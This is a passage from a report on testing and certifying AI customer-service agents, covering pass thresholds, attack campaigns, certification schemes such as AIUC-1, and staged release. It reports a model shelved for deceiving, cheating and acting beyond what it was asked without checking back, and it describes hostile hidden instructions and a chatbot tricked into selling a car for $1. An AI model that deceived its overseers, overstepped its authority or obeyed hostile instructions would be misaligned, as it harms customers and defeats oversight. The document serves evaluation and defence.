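One method is a weighted average. The shop weights each score by importance, adds up the results and compares the total with a pass mark. The alternative is to set floors, or minimum results, for individual scores. The table applies both methods to one set of invented scores.

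| What the assessor measured | Score | Weight | Points | Floor | Floor met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims decided correctly | 97% | 40% | 38.8 | 95% | Yes |
| Replies that are accurate and polite | 96% | 20% | 19.2 | None | – |
| Tool faults that ended in a safe state | 92% | 15% | 13.8 | 90% | Yes |
| Out-of-scope requests passed to an employee | 90% | 10% | 9.0 | 85% | Yes |
| Disputed refunds explained from the records | 90% | 5% | 4.5 | 80% | Yes |
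| Attack campaigns that obtained no other customer's data | 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 100% | **No** |
| **Total** | | | **91.3** | | |

If the pass mark is 90, the agent fails under the floors but passes on the average, even though attackers obtained another customer's data in four campaigns out of ten. The average lets the vendor offset a poor result with a good one. Ordinary accuracy has four times the weight of data protection here, so one extra point of accuracy makes up for four points of leaks. Different weights would change that ratio but still allow the offset.

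Hsu and colleagues favor floors, and in their draft a failed safety floor blocks a Profile even when average performance is high. The institution sets its floors before the runs begin. This timing matters because a manager who has already seen a score of 60% may decide that 55% is enough.

Floors have drawbacks too. An agent that scores 94.9% on ordinary claims fails while one that scores 95.1% passes, though the difference is probably due to chance. A long list of floors can also reject good agents through bad luck. If a good agent has a 5% chance of missing each of ten floors, and the misses are independent, it has about a 40% chance of missing at least one. The shop should therefore set floors only for failures it could not accept, which is why politeness has none in the table. If several agents meet every floor, the shop can reasonably use an average to choose between them.

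### Deploy, restrict or refuse

An agent that fails a floor can't be deployed as tested, but a restriction may remove the harm that the floor guards against. If the agent leaks addresses because its key can read every order, the shop can limit each lookup to the customer's own orders. The restricted agent is a new deployment, so the assessor has to repeat the attack campaigns, and also some ordinary claims in case the restriction broke something. If every restriction that meets the floor leaves the agent too limited to be worth running, the shop should refuse the deployment.

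On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was due in October and was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

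That model might well have passed on an average dominated by coding and office work. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra had already described a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which is effectively a minimum standard. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" does not specify where the bar was or whether the company had fixed it in advance. The refusal also applied to only one version, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

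### Six levels of maturity

Version 0.1 of the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder arranges its requirements in a sequence. McGregor and colleagues designed it mainly to help buyers choose products and to save testers from work that nobody needs yet. An agent is placed on the ladder separately for each task, so it might rank high for refunds and at the bottom for investment advice.

| Level | Question | At the shop |
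|---|---|---|
| R0 Research Grade | Is there evidence that the agent may be able to do the task? | It does well on a researchers' benchmark for shop orders. |
| R1 Capable | Can it do the task in usual circumstances? | It decides ordinary claims correctly. |
| R2 Bounded | Does it stay within its supported tasks? | It declines to give a customer tax advice. |
| R3a Confidential | Does it protect confidential information? | It does not mention one customer's order to another. |
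| R3b Controlled | Does it act at the user's direction? | It gets consent before a serious action, and the user can stop it. |
| R3c Robust | Does it cope with unusual circumstances? | It handles a gift order whose buyer has closed the account. |
| R4 Secure | Does it resist attack and misuse? | A hidden instruction does not produce a payment. |
| R5 Reliable | Is it consistent and helpful in other ways? | It can explain a refusal and behaves predictably. |

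R0 and R1 concern the same ability but need evidence of different quality. McGregor and colleagues accept a poor score on a research benchmark as proof that an agent can't do the task. Because an agent can exploit flaws in such a benchmark, they treat a good score only as a reason to build a stricter one at R1.

"Bounded" comes next because nobody can test confidentiality or robustness for every task an agent might attempt. Once the agent has a list of supported tasks, testers can test only those. They can examine the three R3 properties in parallel. R5 covers any requirements that the other levels leave out.

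McGregor and colleagues give two reasons for putting "Secure" after all of these. First, agents that are not robust, confidential or bounded typically can't be reasonably secure. For example, an agent that mentions other people's orders unprompted is unlikely to withhold them from a thief. Second, security tests often uncover failures of the lower requirements, so a security benchmark can build on the tests for those requirements. Neither reason applies as clearly to "Controlled", because an agent could resist every attack and still give its user no way to interrupt it.

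An agent must reach a minimum score at each step of the ladder. MLCommons illustrates this with invented agents for a small convenience store. One of them, BodegaBot, scores 98% on the research benchmark, 90% for "Capable", 95% for "Bounded" and 84% for "Controlled", but only 23% for "Robust". Its five scores average 78%, but the 23% makes it ineligible for a security test. Another invented agent, InventoryAI, scores 95% on the research benchmark but only 54% at R1, because its makers had tuned it to the benchmark.

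### Results on four real tasks

McGregor and colleagues also looked at how real agents performed on existing research benchmarks for four tasks.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Verdict, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline booking | Book, change, cancel and refund flights under the airline's rules | Not ready for R1 testing |
| Retail orders | Cancel, change, return and exchange orders for an online shop | Not ready for R1 testing |
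| Phone support | Diagnose faults while the customer changes settings on a simulated phone | Not ready for R1 testing |
| Vending-machine management | Run a simulated business by ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees | Possibly ready, after closer study |

For the first three tasks, the measure was success in all four runs. On phone support, the chance that at least one of the four runs would fail was still too high. The retail tasks are the closest to the refund agent's work. They involve 500 customers, 1,000 orders and a rule that allows only one return or modification per order.

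The vending-machine result is harder to interpret. McGregor and colleagues expressed the agents' earnings as a percentage of a $10,000 profit target. They call the target arbitrary, and far higher profits were possible. The best models beat a human in some runs, but in others their performance collapsed after a small misunderstanding, such as misreading a delivery date. A profit target also doesn't measure how an agent earned the money.

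No real agent had therefore reached R1, and the ladder's higher levels were still only planned. The verdicts are a year old and provide little evidence about current models, which McGregor and colleagues expected to cross the threshold soon. The ladder doesn't define that threshold. Moving from R0 to R1 depends on a qualitative judgement that performance is good enough for real use, so a buyer could not calculate from the scores whether an agent had reached R1.

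### Whether security can wait until R4

Attackers will target a shop's agent before it is robust. If nobody builds a security benchmark for refunds until some agent has passed the five levels from R1 to R3c, buyers will have no shared evidence about attacks during the years when agents are weakest. Security also affects the design, so a vendor who has spent a year perfecting an agent that reads customers' messages freely may have to start again to separate that reading from the payment tool.

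One defence of the ladder is that it sets the order in which MLCommons uses its scarce testing effort and is not a recommendation to launch an agent at R3. McGregor and colleagues write that people will be willing to expose an agent to possible attackers once they know it is "Secure", which implies that they should hesitate before then. Testing too early can also give misleading results, because an agent that can't issue refunds will resist every attempt to extract one.

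One of their own examples shows how easily a buyer could launch too soon. A fictional sales agent for car dealers is capable, bounded and controlled, but has mixed results for robustness and confidentiality. They suggest that each dealer could then decide whether to try it out. The agent would negotiate with the public, and some people would try to trick it into selling below cost, which is their example of an attack at R4. They based the case on a real dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The only protection is that a manager must approve each deal, and people who approve an agent's requests all day often miss the bad ones.

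Testing capability before security makes sense when building expensive public benchmarks, but it is unsafe as a launch plan. A shop can test its agent's keys and payment caps on the first day, before it knows how well the model performs. Resistance to attack then has to be a minimum requirement for any agent that reads messages from strangers.

### How many clean runs are enough

If an assessor runs 300 claims and the agent gets none wrong, its true failure rate might still be above zero. An agent that fails once in 1,000 claims will usually get through 300 without a mistake. The assessor can use statistics to put an upper limit on the rate.

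If the agent fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is *(1 − p)^n*. The assessor looks for the value of *p* at which a clean series would be so lucky that it happens only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

This value is the 95% upper bound. For more than about 30 runs it is close to *3/n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

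| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, this supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The 95% describes the test method, under which an agent that fails 1% of the time or more has at most a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure.

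An assessor can allow for failures if she plans for them before the test. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, she needs about 470 runs if she allows one failure, 630 if she allows two and 770 if she allows three. Good agents are more likely to pass the longer tests. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, but a 46% chance of passing a test of 770 runs with three failures allowed.

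The assessor has to choose the plan beforehand and stick to it. Suppose a vendor's agent fails 1% of the time and the vendor repeats the 300-run test until it gets one with no failures. Each test has a 5% chance of being clean, so over ten tests the vendor has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean result. If the vendor repairs the agent after a failure, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different version.

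The runs also have to cover different claims. Suppose the agent always gets gift orders wrong, and one order in ten is a gift. An assessor who picks ten claims at random and runs each 30 times will have 300 results, but there is a 35% chance that the ten include no gift orders. She could then report a failure rate below 1% for an agent that fails 10% of customers. The 1% bound holds for 300 claims drawn at random from the shop's real business.

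### Why the bound does not cover attackers

A random sample of claims represents only customers who aren't trying to break the agent. Suppose the agent pays any claim that comes with a letter from a court, and one honest claim in 10,000 includes one. A test of 300 random claims has a 97% chance of missing this fault, and the resulting upper bound of 1% on the failure rate is correct for honest customers. But an attacker who learns about the fault will attach a court letter to every claim, and the agent will fail on all of them.

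The assessor can count attack campaigns instead of claims. The security criterion for the refund agent allowed at most 1 campaign in 20 to obtain an undeserved refund. If the shop ran only 20 campaigns and one succeeded, the agent would have met the criterion as worded, but the true success rate could be as high as 22%. To support a claim that the rate is below 5%, the assessor needs 59 campaigns with no successes, or 93 with one. At up to 100 messages per campaign, 59 campaigns could take 5,900 messages.

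Even then, the figure applies only to attackers like the ones she hired, using the methods they knew. In CAISI's hijacking tests, the old attacks succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks reached 81%. A larger sample of the old attacks would have made the 11% figure more precise, but it would not have shown how much more often new attacks could succeed.

A security report should therefore describe the attackers' skill, tools and available time, as well as the number of campaigns. "Four experienced testers failed to obtain an address in ten working days" sounds less impressive than "below 5% with 95% confidence", but it lets a buyer judge whether her own attackers are likely to try harder.

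### Setting the threshold by the loss

The arithmetic so far tells the shop how many runs a threshold needs, but leaves open whether the threshold should be 5% or 0.1%. That depends on what a failure costs, and the earlier formula for losses from hidden instructions works for any kind of failure:

*expected monthly loss = failure rate × cases per month × loss per failure*

The shop can decide what loss it would tolerate and calculate the acceptable failure rate from that. The figures below are invented and are based on 2,000 claims a month and a tolerable loss of £400 for each kind of failure.

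| Failure | Loss each time | Highest acceptable rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply gives the wrong returns deadline | £4 of an employee's time | 5% | 60 |
| The agent refunds a claim it should refuse | £38 | 0.53% | 570 |
| The reply contains another customer's address | £5,000 | 0.004% | 75,000 |

Hsu and colleagues suggest extra runs where mistakes have more serious consequences, and the last column shows how steeply the number of runs rises. A larger shop would not automatically need a stricter threshold, because with ten times the claims it would lose ten times as much but could probably afford the loss.

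The shop should put both the observed error rate and its 95% upper bound into the formula. If the agent wrongly pays 2 claims in 1,000, the observed rate is 0.2% and the expected loss is £152 a month, which is within the £400 limit. The upper bound is about 0.63%, which gives a loss of roughly £480 and exceeds the limit. The shop could test more claims to narrow the gap between the two rates, or launch with a monthly cap on refunds and use live results to judge whether the agent stays within the limit.

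### Harm too rare to count

The calculation does not work for the leaked address. Few shops could afford 75,000 runs, and an agent that met the threshold exactly would still disclose about one address a year. The £5,000 is also close to a guess. It might cover an apology and a lawyer's letter, but no sum would be right if the stranger turns out to be a violent former partner. Raising the figure to £500,000 would lower the acceptable rate a hundredfold and require 7.5 million runs.

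Expected loss also doesn't distinguish small, regular losses from a rare catastrophe. A loss of £100 every month and a 1 in 10,000 monthly chance of losing £1 million have the same expected value, but only the second could bankrupt the shop. Because the formula gives only an average, it doesn't show how bad one month could be if failures happen together, such as when a faulty update makes the agent mishandle every claim on the same afternoon. It also counts only the shop's losses, although the person whose address leaked bears most of the harm and never agreed to the threshold.

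Where counting fails, the shop needs an argument for why the harm can't happen. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power call this a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured arguments about risk, based on evidence. OpenAI wants this kind of documentation before training runs for its most advanced models, but admits that it will be difficult to make the arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

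A shop's case can be much simpler because its agent does less. The agent can leak Ben's address to Ann only if it can obtain it. It can't if the database returns only Ann's orders, each customer has a separate memory, and no other tool returns customer records. An assessor can check each of these conditions directly with a few attempts.

The argument is much weaker if it rests on two unreliable barriers. Suppose the model obeys 1% of hostile messages and a filter misses 1% of bad replies. If the barriers failed independently, 1 in 10,000 hostile messages would cause a leak, but an attacker will look for a message that gets past both. If the shop can't find a barrier that holds whatever the model does, it should remove the agent's access to addresses.

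## Who assesses, what a certificate says and how long it holds

A buyer's trust in a report of 300 clean runs should depend on who did the testing. The shop may be in a hurry to launch, the vendor wants a sale, and an outside assessor may hope for repeat business from whichever of them pays. The result also becomes less reliable over time, because the shop keeps changing its agent and attackers keep getting better.

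### Three levels of assurance

Hsu and colleagues sort Profiles into three levels according to who produced the evidence.

| Level | What happens | What the shop may claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Asserted | Staff compile the Profile from documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent. | This is what it believes it has deployed. |
| 2 Validated | The shop tests its own agent in its own environment. | No critical control failed under the conditions it tested. |
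| 3 Verified | A qualified outside assessor runs the tests and signs a report. | The same, on somebody else's evidence. |

Suppose the shop's policy forbids the agent to change bank details, but the payment key allows it. At Level 1, someone who compares the policy with the settings might notice and record the conflict. At Level 2, a tester tries the key and confirms that it allows the change.

Level 3 uses the same testing software as Level 2, but an outside assessor is in charge. This protects a buyer against a shop that misreports its results. It helps less when the tests are weak, because an assessor who reuses the shop's test cases will miss any problem those cases don't cover. The assessor also needs the shop's own approval logs to judge whether employees really check the agent's proposals.

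The results in a Benchmarked Profile get a separate flag for comparability and do not count towards the levels, because they add no assurance about the live agent.

An institution can reach different levels on the Profile's four axes (autonomy, domain, actions and controls). The headline level is the lowest of them:

*headline level = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)*

Suppose an outside firm tests the refund agent's keys and limits, and the shop tests how the agent hands cases to employees, but nobody tests whether the agent recognises a trade customer. Actions and controls are at Level 3, autonomy is at Level 2 and the domain is at Level 1, so the headline is Level 1, the lowest of the four. Without this rule, the vendor could advertise the whole agent as independently verified. The rule is strict, but the Profile also lists all four levels, so a buyer who cares mostly about payments can look up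 the relevant ones.

The levels grade the evidence, not the quality of the agent, so an agent with a generous £500 limit could reach Level 3 while a more cautious one stays at Level 1.

### The Common Criteria

Hsu and colleagues cite the Common Criteria as a precedent. This is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. It has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, evaluators check that the product's security functions work as described. At EAL7, the developer must also supply a formal, mathematical verification of the design.

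According to *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), these levels raise the rigour of the evaluation independently of the security functions that the developer claims. A buyer therefore has to read the claim before the grade, because a laboratory could rigorously test whether the refund agent encrypts its log and award a high grade without checking whether the agent pays strangers.

Even EAL1 involves an outside evaluator, so the Profile's first two levels have no counterpart in the Common Criteria. But the Profile has only one level for outside testing, whether the assessor spends two days on it or three months. A shop that pays for Level 3 should ask for the number of runs, the test cases and the time the assessor spent.

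### AIUC-1 and its 51 requirements

Level 3 Profiles are still a proposal, but companies can already buy a certificate for an agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched a private standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. The July 2026 release has 51 active requirements in six areas. AIUC included its text in the *Response to Consultation* it sent to the Financial Stability Board that month.

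| Area | Requirements | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | One customer's data does not reach another. |
| Security | 10 | Outside experts test how the agent copes with hostile instructions. |
| Safety | 12 | The company tests the agent before deployment and records who approved it. |
| Reliability | 4 | The agent cannot make unauthorised tool calls. |
| Accountability | 15 | A named person approves each important change. |
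| Society | 2 | Safeguards prevent use of the agent for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. |

Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company "should" have and others that it "may" add. (An online registry holds the official list of mandatory and supplemental evidence.) For tool calls, AIUC says a company should restrict the agent to approved functions, set rate limits and transaction caps, and monitor what the agent does. Human approval of sensitive actions, tamper-evident logs and a full record of how agents delegate work to one another are only "may" controls, although an investigator would want the logs and the delegation record after a disputed refund.

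AIUC also describes some whole requirements as optional, including continuing to monitor the agent's risks and giving users a way to pause or redirect it. A buyer who needs either should check that the vendor chose to include it.

The accountability requirements are mainly for plans, policies and records. A company needs a written plan for each of three failures: security breaches, harmful outputs and invented information. Each plan must name its owners. Someone must approve changes such as switching models, substantially rewriting the standing instructions or removing a safeguard. The company must also vet its suppliers, review its own decisions every quarter, keep logs and tell users they are dealing with an AI.

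These requirements would have helped with the unexplained £900 refund, but they leave gaps. The shop could name a different person for each plan and each type of change without making anyone answerable for the whole deployment. The plans for harmful and invented outputs cover significant harm to customers, so they might not help Ben, whom the agent wrongly refused £38. The requirements also don't include a drill to test the plans.

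AIUC relies much more on testing to assess the agent's behaviour. Outside experts must test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, answers outside its remit, invented information, unsafe tool calls and any other risks the company has defined. The controls call for tests against hostile instructions equally often. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by the security vendor Mindgard, puts the number of adversarial scenarios at more than 5,000, with quarterly updates.

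The requirements set no pass mark for these tests, such as a maximum attack success rate. They call for qualified testers, a defined scope, and records of the results and repairs. Two agents could both hold the certificate and have very different results, so a buyer needs the test report.

AIUC's worked example is an unauthorised refund. The company being assessed shows the assessor its list of permitted tools, its transaction limits and its records of tool calls. An independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, and the report gives the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repairs and the remaining risk. AIUC leaves the institution using the agent to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

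This is close to the criteria for the shop's own agent. AIUC distinguishes certification, which ordinarily indicates that specified criteria are met, from an assessment of whether the controls suit a particular deployment and work there. If a vendor's refund agent is certified and the shop then connects it to a payment key with broader permissions, the certificate does not show that the shop's version is safe.

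### Who tests, who certifies and who sells the insurance

Accredited audit firms examine an applicant's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, estimates that the process takes four to eight weeks for most applicants. AIUC's own team first helps the applicant identify gaps. The body that issues the certificate has therefore helped the applicant prepare for the final audit, although the Cloud Security Alliance describes that audit as an independent evaluation of the evidence.

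In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser describes the certification's conflicts of interest. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificate makes available. The vendor decides which agent to submit and chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

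Auditors also have a commercial interest in certification. When the audit firm Sensiba announced its provisional accreditation, it called AIUC-1 the "most technically grounded certification available for AI agents today". Schellman's chief executive asked in Fortune who audits the AI auditors, and her article, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), discloses that her firm sells such services. AIUC also discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence".

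AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed. This argument is stronger the more of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC could earn £10,000 by certifying a doubtful agent that has a 5% chance of causing a £500,000 claim. If AIUC bore the whole claim, it could expect a net loss of £15,000. If another insurer bore nine-tenths of the claim, AIUC could expect a net gain of £7,500.

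The incentive also applies only to losses that the policy covers. A customer whose address leaks may suffer harm that no insurer pays for. A buyer should ask who carries the risk, up to what limit, and whether the policy excludes failures such as prompt injection.

AIUC makes its case to the Financial Stability Board by describing controls and tests, but does not compare how often certified and uncertified agents fail. That comparison would be much better evidence, and an insurer should be well placed to make it from its claims. The agents compared would have to do similar work with similar access. The comparison would also have to allow for careful vendors probably being more likely to seek a certificate, since their agents might have failed less often anyway. It would also need a large sample. If 100 certified agents caused two serious claims in a year and 100 similar uncertified ones caused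 four, chance could easily explain the difference.

In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The partners describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). SOC 2 is the AICPA's established form of report on a supplier's general controls, such as who can log in to its systems.

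The combination makes sense, because a well-tested agent is still at risk if any vendor employee can change its instructions. The AICPA also has an authority that a startup lacks. But its involvement does not by itself remove the conflicts Zeltser describes, so a buyer should ask whether AIUC still runs the tests and issues the certificate.

Buyers also need to know what a certificate covers. In November, BlackLine said that it was the first agentic financial operations platform to earn AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A platform may contain many agents, so a customer should follow Zeltser's advice and find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditors examined, and ask for the latest quarterly test as well as the annual audit.

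### Audits of companies

Some certificates and audits concern a whole organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, which includes its policies, roles and procedures for handling risk. Hsu and colleagues point out that certification to this standard does not cover how any particular agent behaves. The shop could have excellent procedures for setting refund limits and still run a harness with the wrong limit.

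Auditors examine individual systems, but only a sample of them. Sprinto's *ISO 42001 recertification*, a vendor's guide, describes a visit of three to seven days in which auditors trace about 10 to 20 AI systems from end to end. In a company with 400 agents, most would not be traced.

ISO/IEC 42001 has stronger oversight of its certifiers. They have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in July 2025, and outside accreditation bodies assess the certifiers. BSI, for example, is accredited by three such bodies for its ISO/IEC 42001 work. It also audits operational controls for AIUC-1, but AIUC itself grants that accreditation.

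From 2028, Illinois law will require large developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models) to undergo an independent audit every year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* in July 2026. These audits concern the developer as a company, so they would not reveal a payment key with overly broad permissions at a shop that uses the developer's model.

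| Scheme | Subject | Assessor | Duration or frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Reliability Profile, Level 3 | One deployment | A qualified outsider, under rules still to be settled | One month in the draft's examples, or until a material change |
| AIUC-1 | Named agent systems | Auditors accredited by AIUC, and AIUC itself | One year, with tests every three months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | Accredited certification bodies | Three years |
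| Illinois law, from 2028 | A large frontier developer | An independent auditor | Every year |

Two developers voluntarily brought in outside evaluators in late 2026. Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

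An assessor's right to publish is a useful test of independence for smaller assessments too. If the vendor can suppress a bad report and hire someone else, buyers will see only favorable reports. The shop could ask a vendor to disclose every assessment it commissioned in the past year, including any it abandoned. Hsu and colleagues leave most such rules for later, including what qualifies an assessor, which conflicts of interest to forbid and whether a registry should check a sample of Profiles.

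### Whether two assessors would agree

An independent assessor is of limited use if another would have given a different grade. Naik and colleagues measured how far assessors agree when using AgentStripes, their scheme for grading one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes. The scheme covers 40 capabilities, such as preventing endless runs and protecting passwords. Judges rate each capability from 0 to 3 and separately record the strength of the evidence, which ranges from documents at the weakest to independent tests at the strongest. They can award more than two stripes only if they have seen safety features work in actual runs.

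In October 2026, Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents, using only code and documents. The judges were language models, and fixed rules turned their ratings into a level. Seventeen agents earned one stripe and one earned two. The other 12 got no level because the judges had not seen the files they needed.

When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results (90%) stayed the same. When Naik and colleagues changed which evidence the judges saw, only 11 of 22 (50%) did. Two sets of labels assigned at random in the study's proportions (17, 12 and 1) would match about 48% of the time. Agreement on identical evidence is therefore well above chance, but agreement on different evidence may be no better than chance if those 22 agents had a similar mix of results.

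Human assessors might do better or worse. Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing the first results, and they describe the levels as not yet validated. Still, in human assessments, choosing the evidence probably matters at least as much as judging it. Auditors who would agree after reading the same folder may disagree if each chooses what to inspect. A certificate should come with a list of the files, settings and runs that the assessor examined.

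A scheme's owner could test whether assessors agree by sending two to the same agent, letting each collect evidence, and publishing how often their grades match. Doing this for one assessment in twenty would add about 5% to the total cost.

### Changes that end a result

A grade applies only to the agent that was examined, even if every assessor agrees on it. Hsu and colleagues want each Profile to list the changes that would void it. These include a new domain, a more serious class of action, the removal of a critical control, new routes for delegation between agents, and any change to the model or harness that could alter tested behaviour. Other changes require partial retesting, and some have no effect.

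They leave open which changes require full retesting and which require only partial retesting. If a change voids the result, the shop might reassess the new version before putting it into service. For a smaller change, it might repeat only the listed tests before the change goes live.

| Change | Treatment | What the shop repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor supplies a new model | Void | All tests of behaviour, plus a check of the settings |
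| The agent gains a tool for issuing vouchers | Void | The full assessment |
| The shop starts selling to trade customers | Void | The full assessment, with trade claims added |
| An engineer removes the £50 limit | Void | Nothing, if the shop restores the limit and checks that it works |
| The payment company changes its software | Partial | Lost confirmations, duplicate refunds and caps |
| The returns period changes from 30 to 60 days | Partial | Ordinary claims, especially those near the deadline |
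| A new manager becomes the agent's owner | Partial | The test of whether she can stop and explain the agent |
| The website gets a new logo | None | Nothing |

Hsu and colleagues appear to treat a new owner as a change that voids a Profile. That seems too strict for the shop, since the agent behaves as before and one test would show whether the new manager can do the job.

AIUC prefers targeted reassessment where the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. Showing this is fairly easy for ordinary software, since a new payment cap can't change how the agent reads a delivery note, but much harder for anything the model reads. A paragraph about vouchers in the standing instructions might change how the model applies the refund rules, because both are part of the same text. After any change to that text, the shop should run a sample drawn from all its behaviour tests.

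Some of AIUC's triggers, such as a serious incident, a new threat or a shift in the data, can occur without any action by the shop. After Christmas, for example, gift returns might rise from one claim in ten to one in three. The agent would be the same, but the earlier random sample of claims would no longer represent the shop's business.

A vendor may also change a model without telling anyone. The shop could catch large changes by running 30 fixed test claims every night. If an update made the agent fail one claim in ten, the first night's run would have a 96% chance of at least one failure. If it made the agent fail only one claim in a hundred, the chance would be 26%.

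An expiry date guards against changes that nobody notices. Hsu and colleagues use a one-month expiry in their examples and raise the possibility of revoking a Profile automatically unless the institution renews it on fresh evidence. A small shop could hardly afford a full set of attack campaigns every month, but it could renew monthly using cheap checks and repeat the campaigns every few months. If it only tested quarterly, a vendor that updated its agent every month could release two versions between tests.

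### Staged release and monitoring

No test before launch can include everything that real customers do, so the shop can limit the damage by giving the agent its work gradually. With 2,000 claims a month, the plan might look like this:

| Stage | Share of claims | What employees check | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial without payments, two weeks | None; the agent proposes and employees decide | Every disagreement | The shop can explain each disagreement and has fixed the agent's errors. |
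| Limited release, one month | 15% | Every refund, on the same day | No wrong refund in 300 claims |
| Wider release, one month | 50% | One claim in five | No more errors than in the test, allowing for chance |
| Full release | 100% | A random 50 claims a week | – |

A limited release with no wrong refunds supports the same 1% bound as 300 clean test runs. At any stage, a single disclosure of another customer's data should stop the agent. The shop also has to keep the previous version, or enough employees to take over, so that it can go back a stage.

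A first month without incidents is weak evidence that the agent can resist attacks, since fraudsters may not have noticed it yet. The shop should keep its caps low until the agent has passed the attack campaigns, even if it handles honest customers well.

Monitoring at full release detects sudden failures much better than gradual ones. If the agent gets 1% of claims wrong, a weekly sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of containing an error. If the rate doubles to 2%, the chance rises to 64%. A week with an error is therefore weak evidence that the rate has doubled, and the shop may need months to notice the change. The shop can also track signals that cover every claim, such as refunds per hour, blocked tool calls and complaints. Hsu and colleagues cite NIST guidance on how hard such monitoring is when logs are spread across several systems, and they accept that some risk remains between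 observations.

### What NIST's proof shows

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), by a senior scientist at NIST, contains a proof that bears on whether any approval could be permanent. According to NIST, which announced the proof in June, it shows that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against hostile prompts, and that "one and done" security must therefore be replaced by constant searching and updating.

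Vassilev treats a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. In the main version, prompts can be of any length and computing power is unlimited. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless sentence at the start. The proof adapts an argument that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

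1. Take the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some *x*, however large *n* is. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof.
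3. This program needs only some fixed code and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. If *n* is a million, that is 20 bits. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits.
4. A program shorter than *n* bits would then output *x*, although the checker has verified that no such program exists. This is a contradiction, so for large *n* the checker can't verify the statement for any *x*.

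The argument shows that the checker cannot establish some true statements about forbidden prompts, but those statements concern the length of the programs that could produce a prompt. Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy, which does not follow from the argument. The same four steps would apply to a guardrail that blocked every prompt, which would be useless but impossible to evade.

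Vassilev gives a second version of the argument for real models, which accept only prompts of limited length. This version has a further difficulty, because the search program has to contain the checker. A prompt of a million tokens, at about four characters each, takes up roughly 32 million bits, while a guardrail built on a model with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion. Unless the guardrail could be compressed about 500-fold, the search program would be longer than any prompt that fits, and step 4 would produce no contradiction.

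The practical advice is still sound, but experiments support it better than the proof does. In one study, adaptive attackers defeated most of the twelve published defences, and participants in Gray Swan's competition found a way past every model. Those experiments also provide rates, whereas the proof doesn't show how many hostile prompts exist or how long it would take to find one, so the shop can't use it to decide whether to retest every week or every year.

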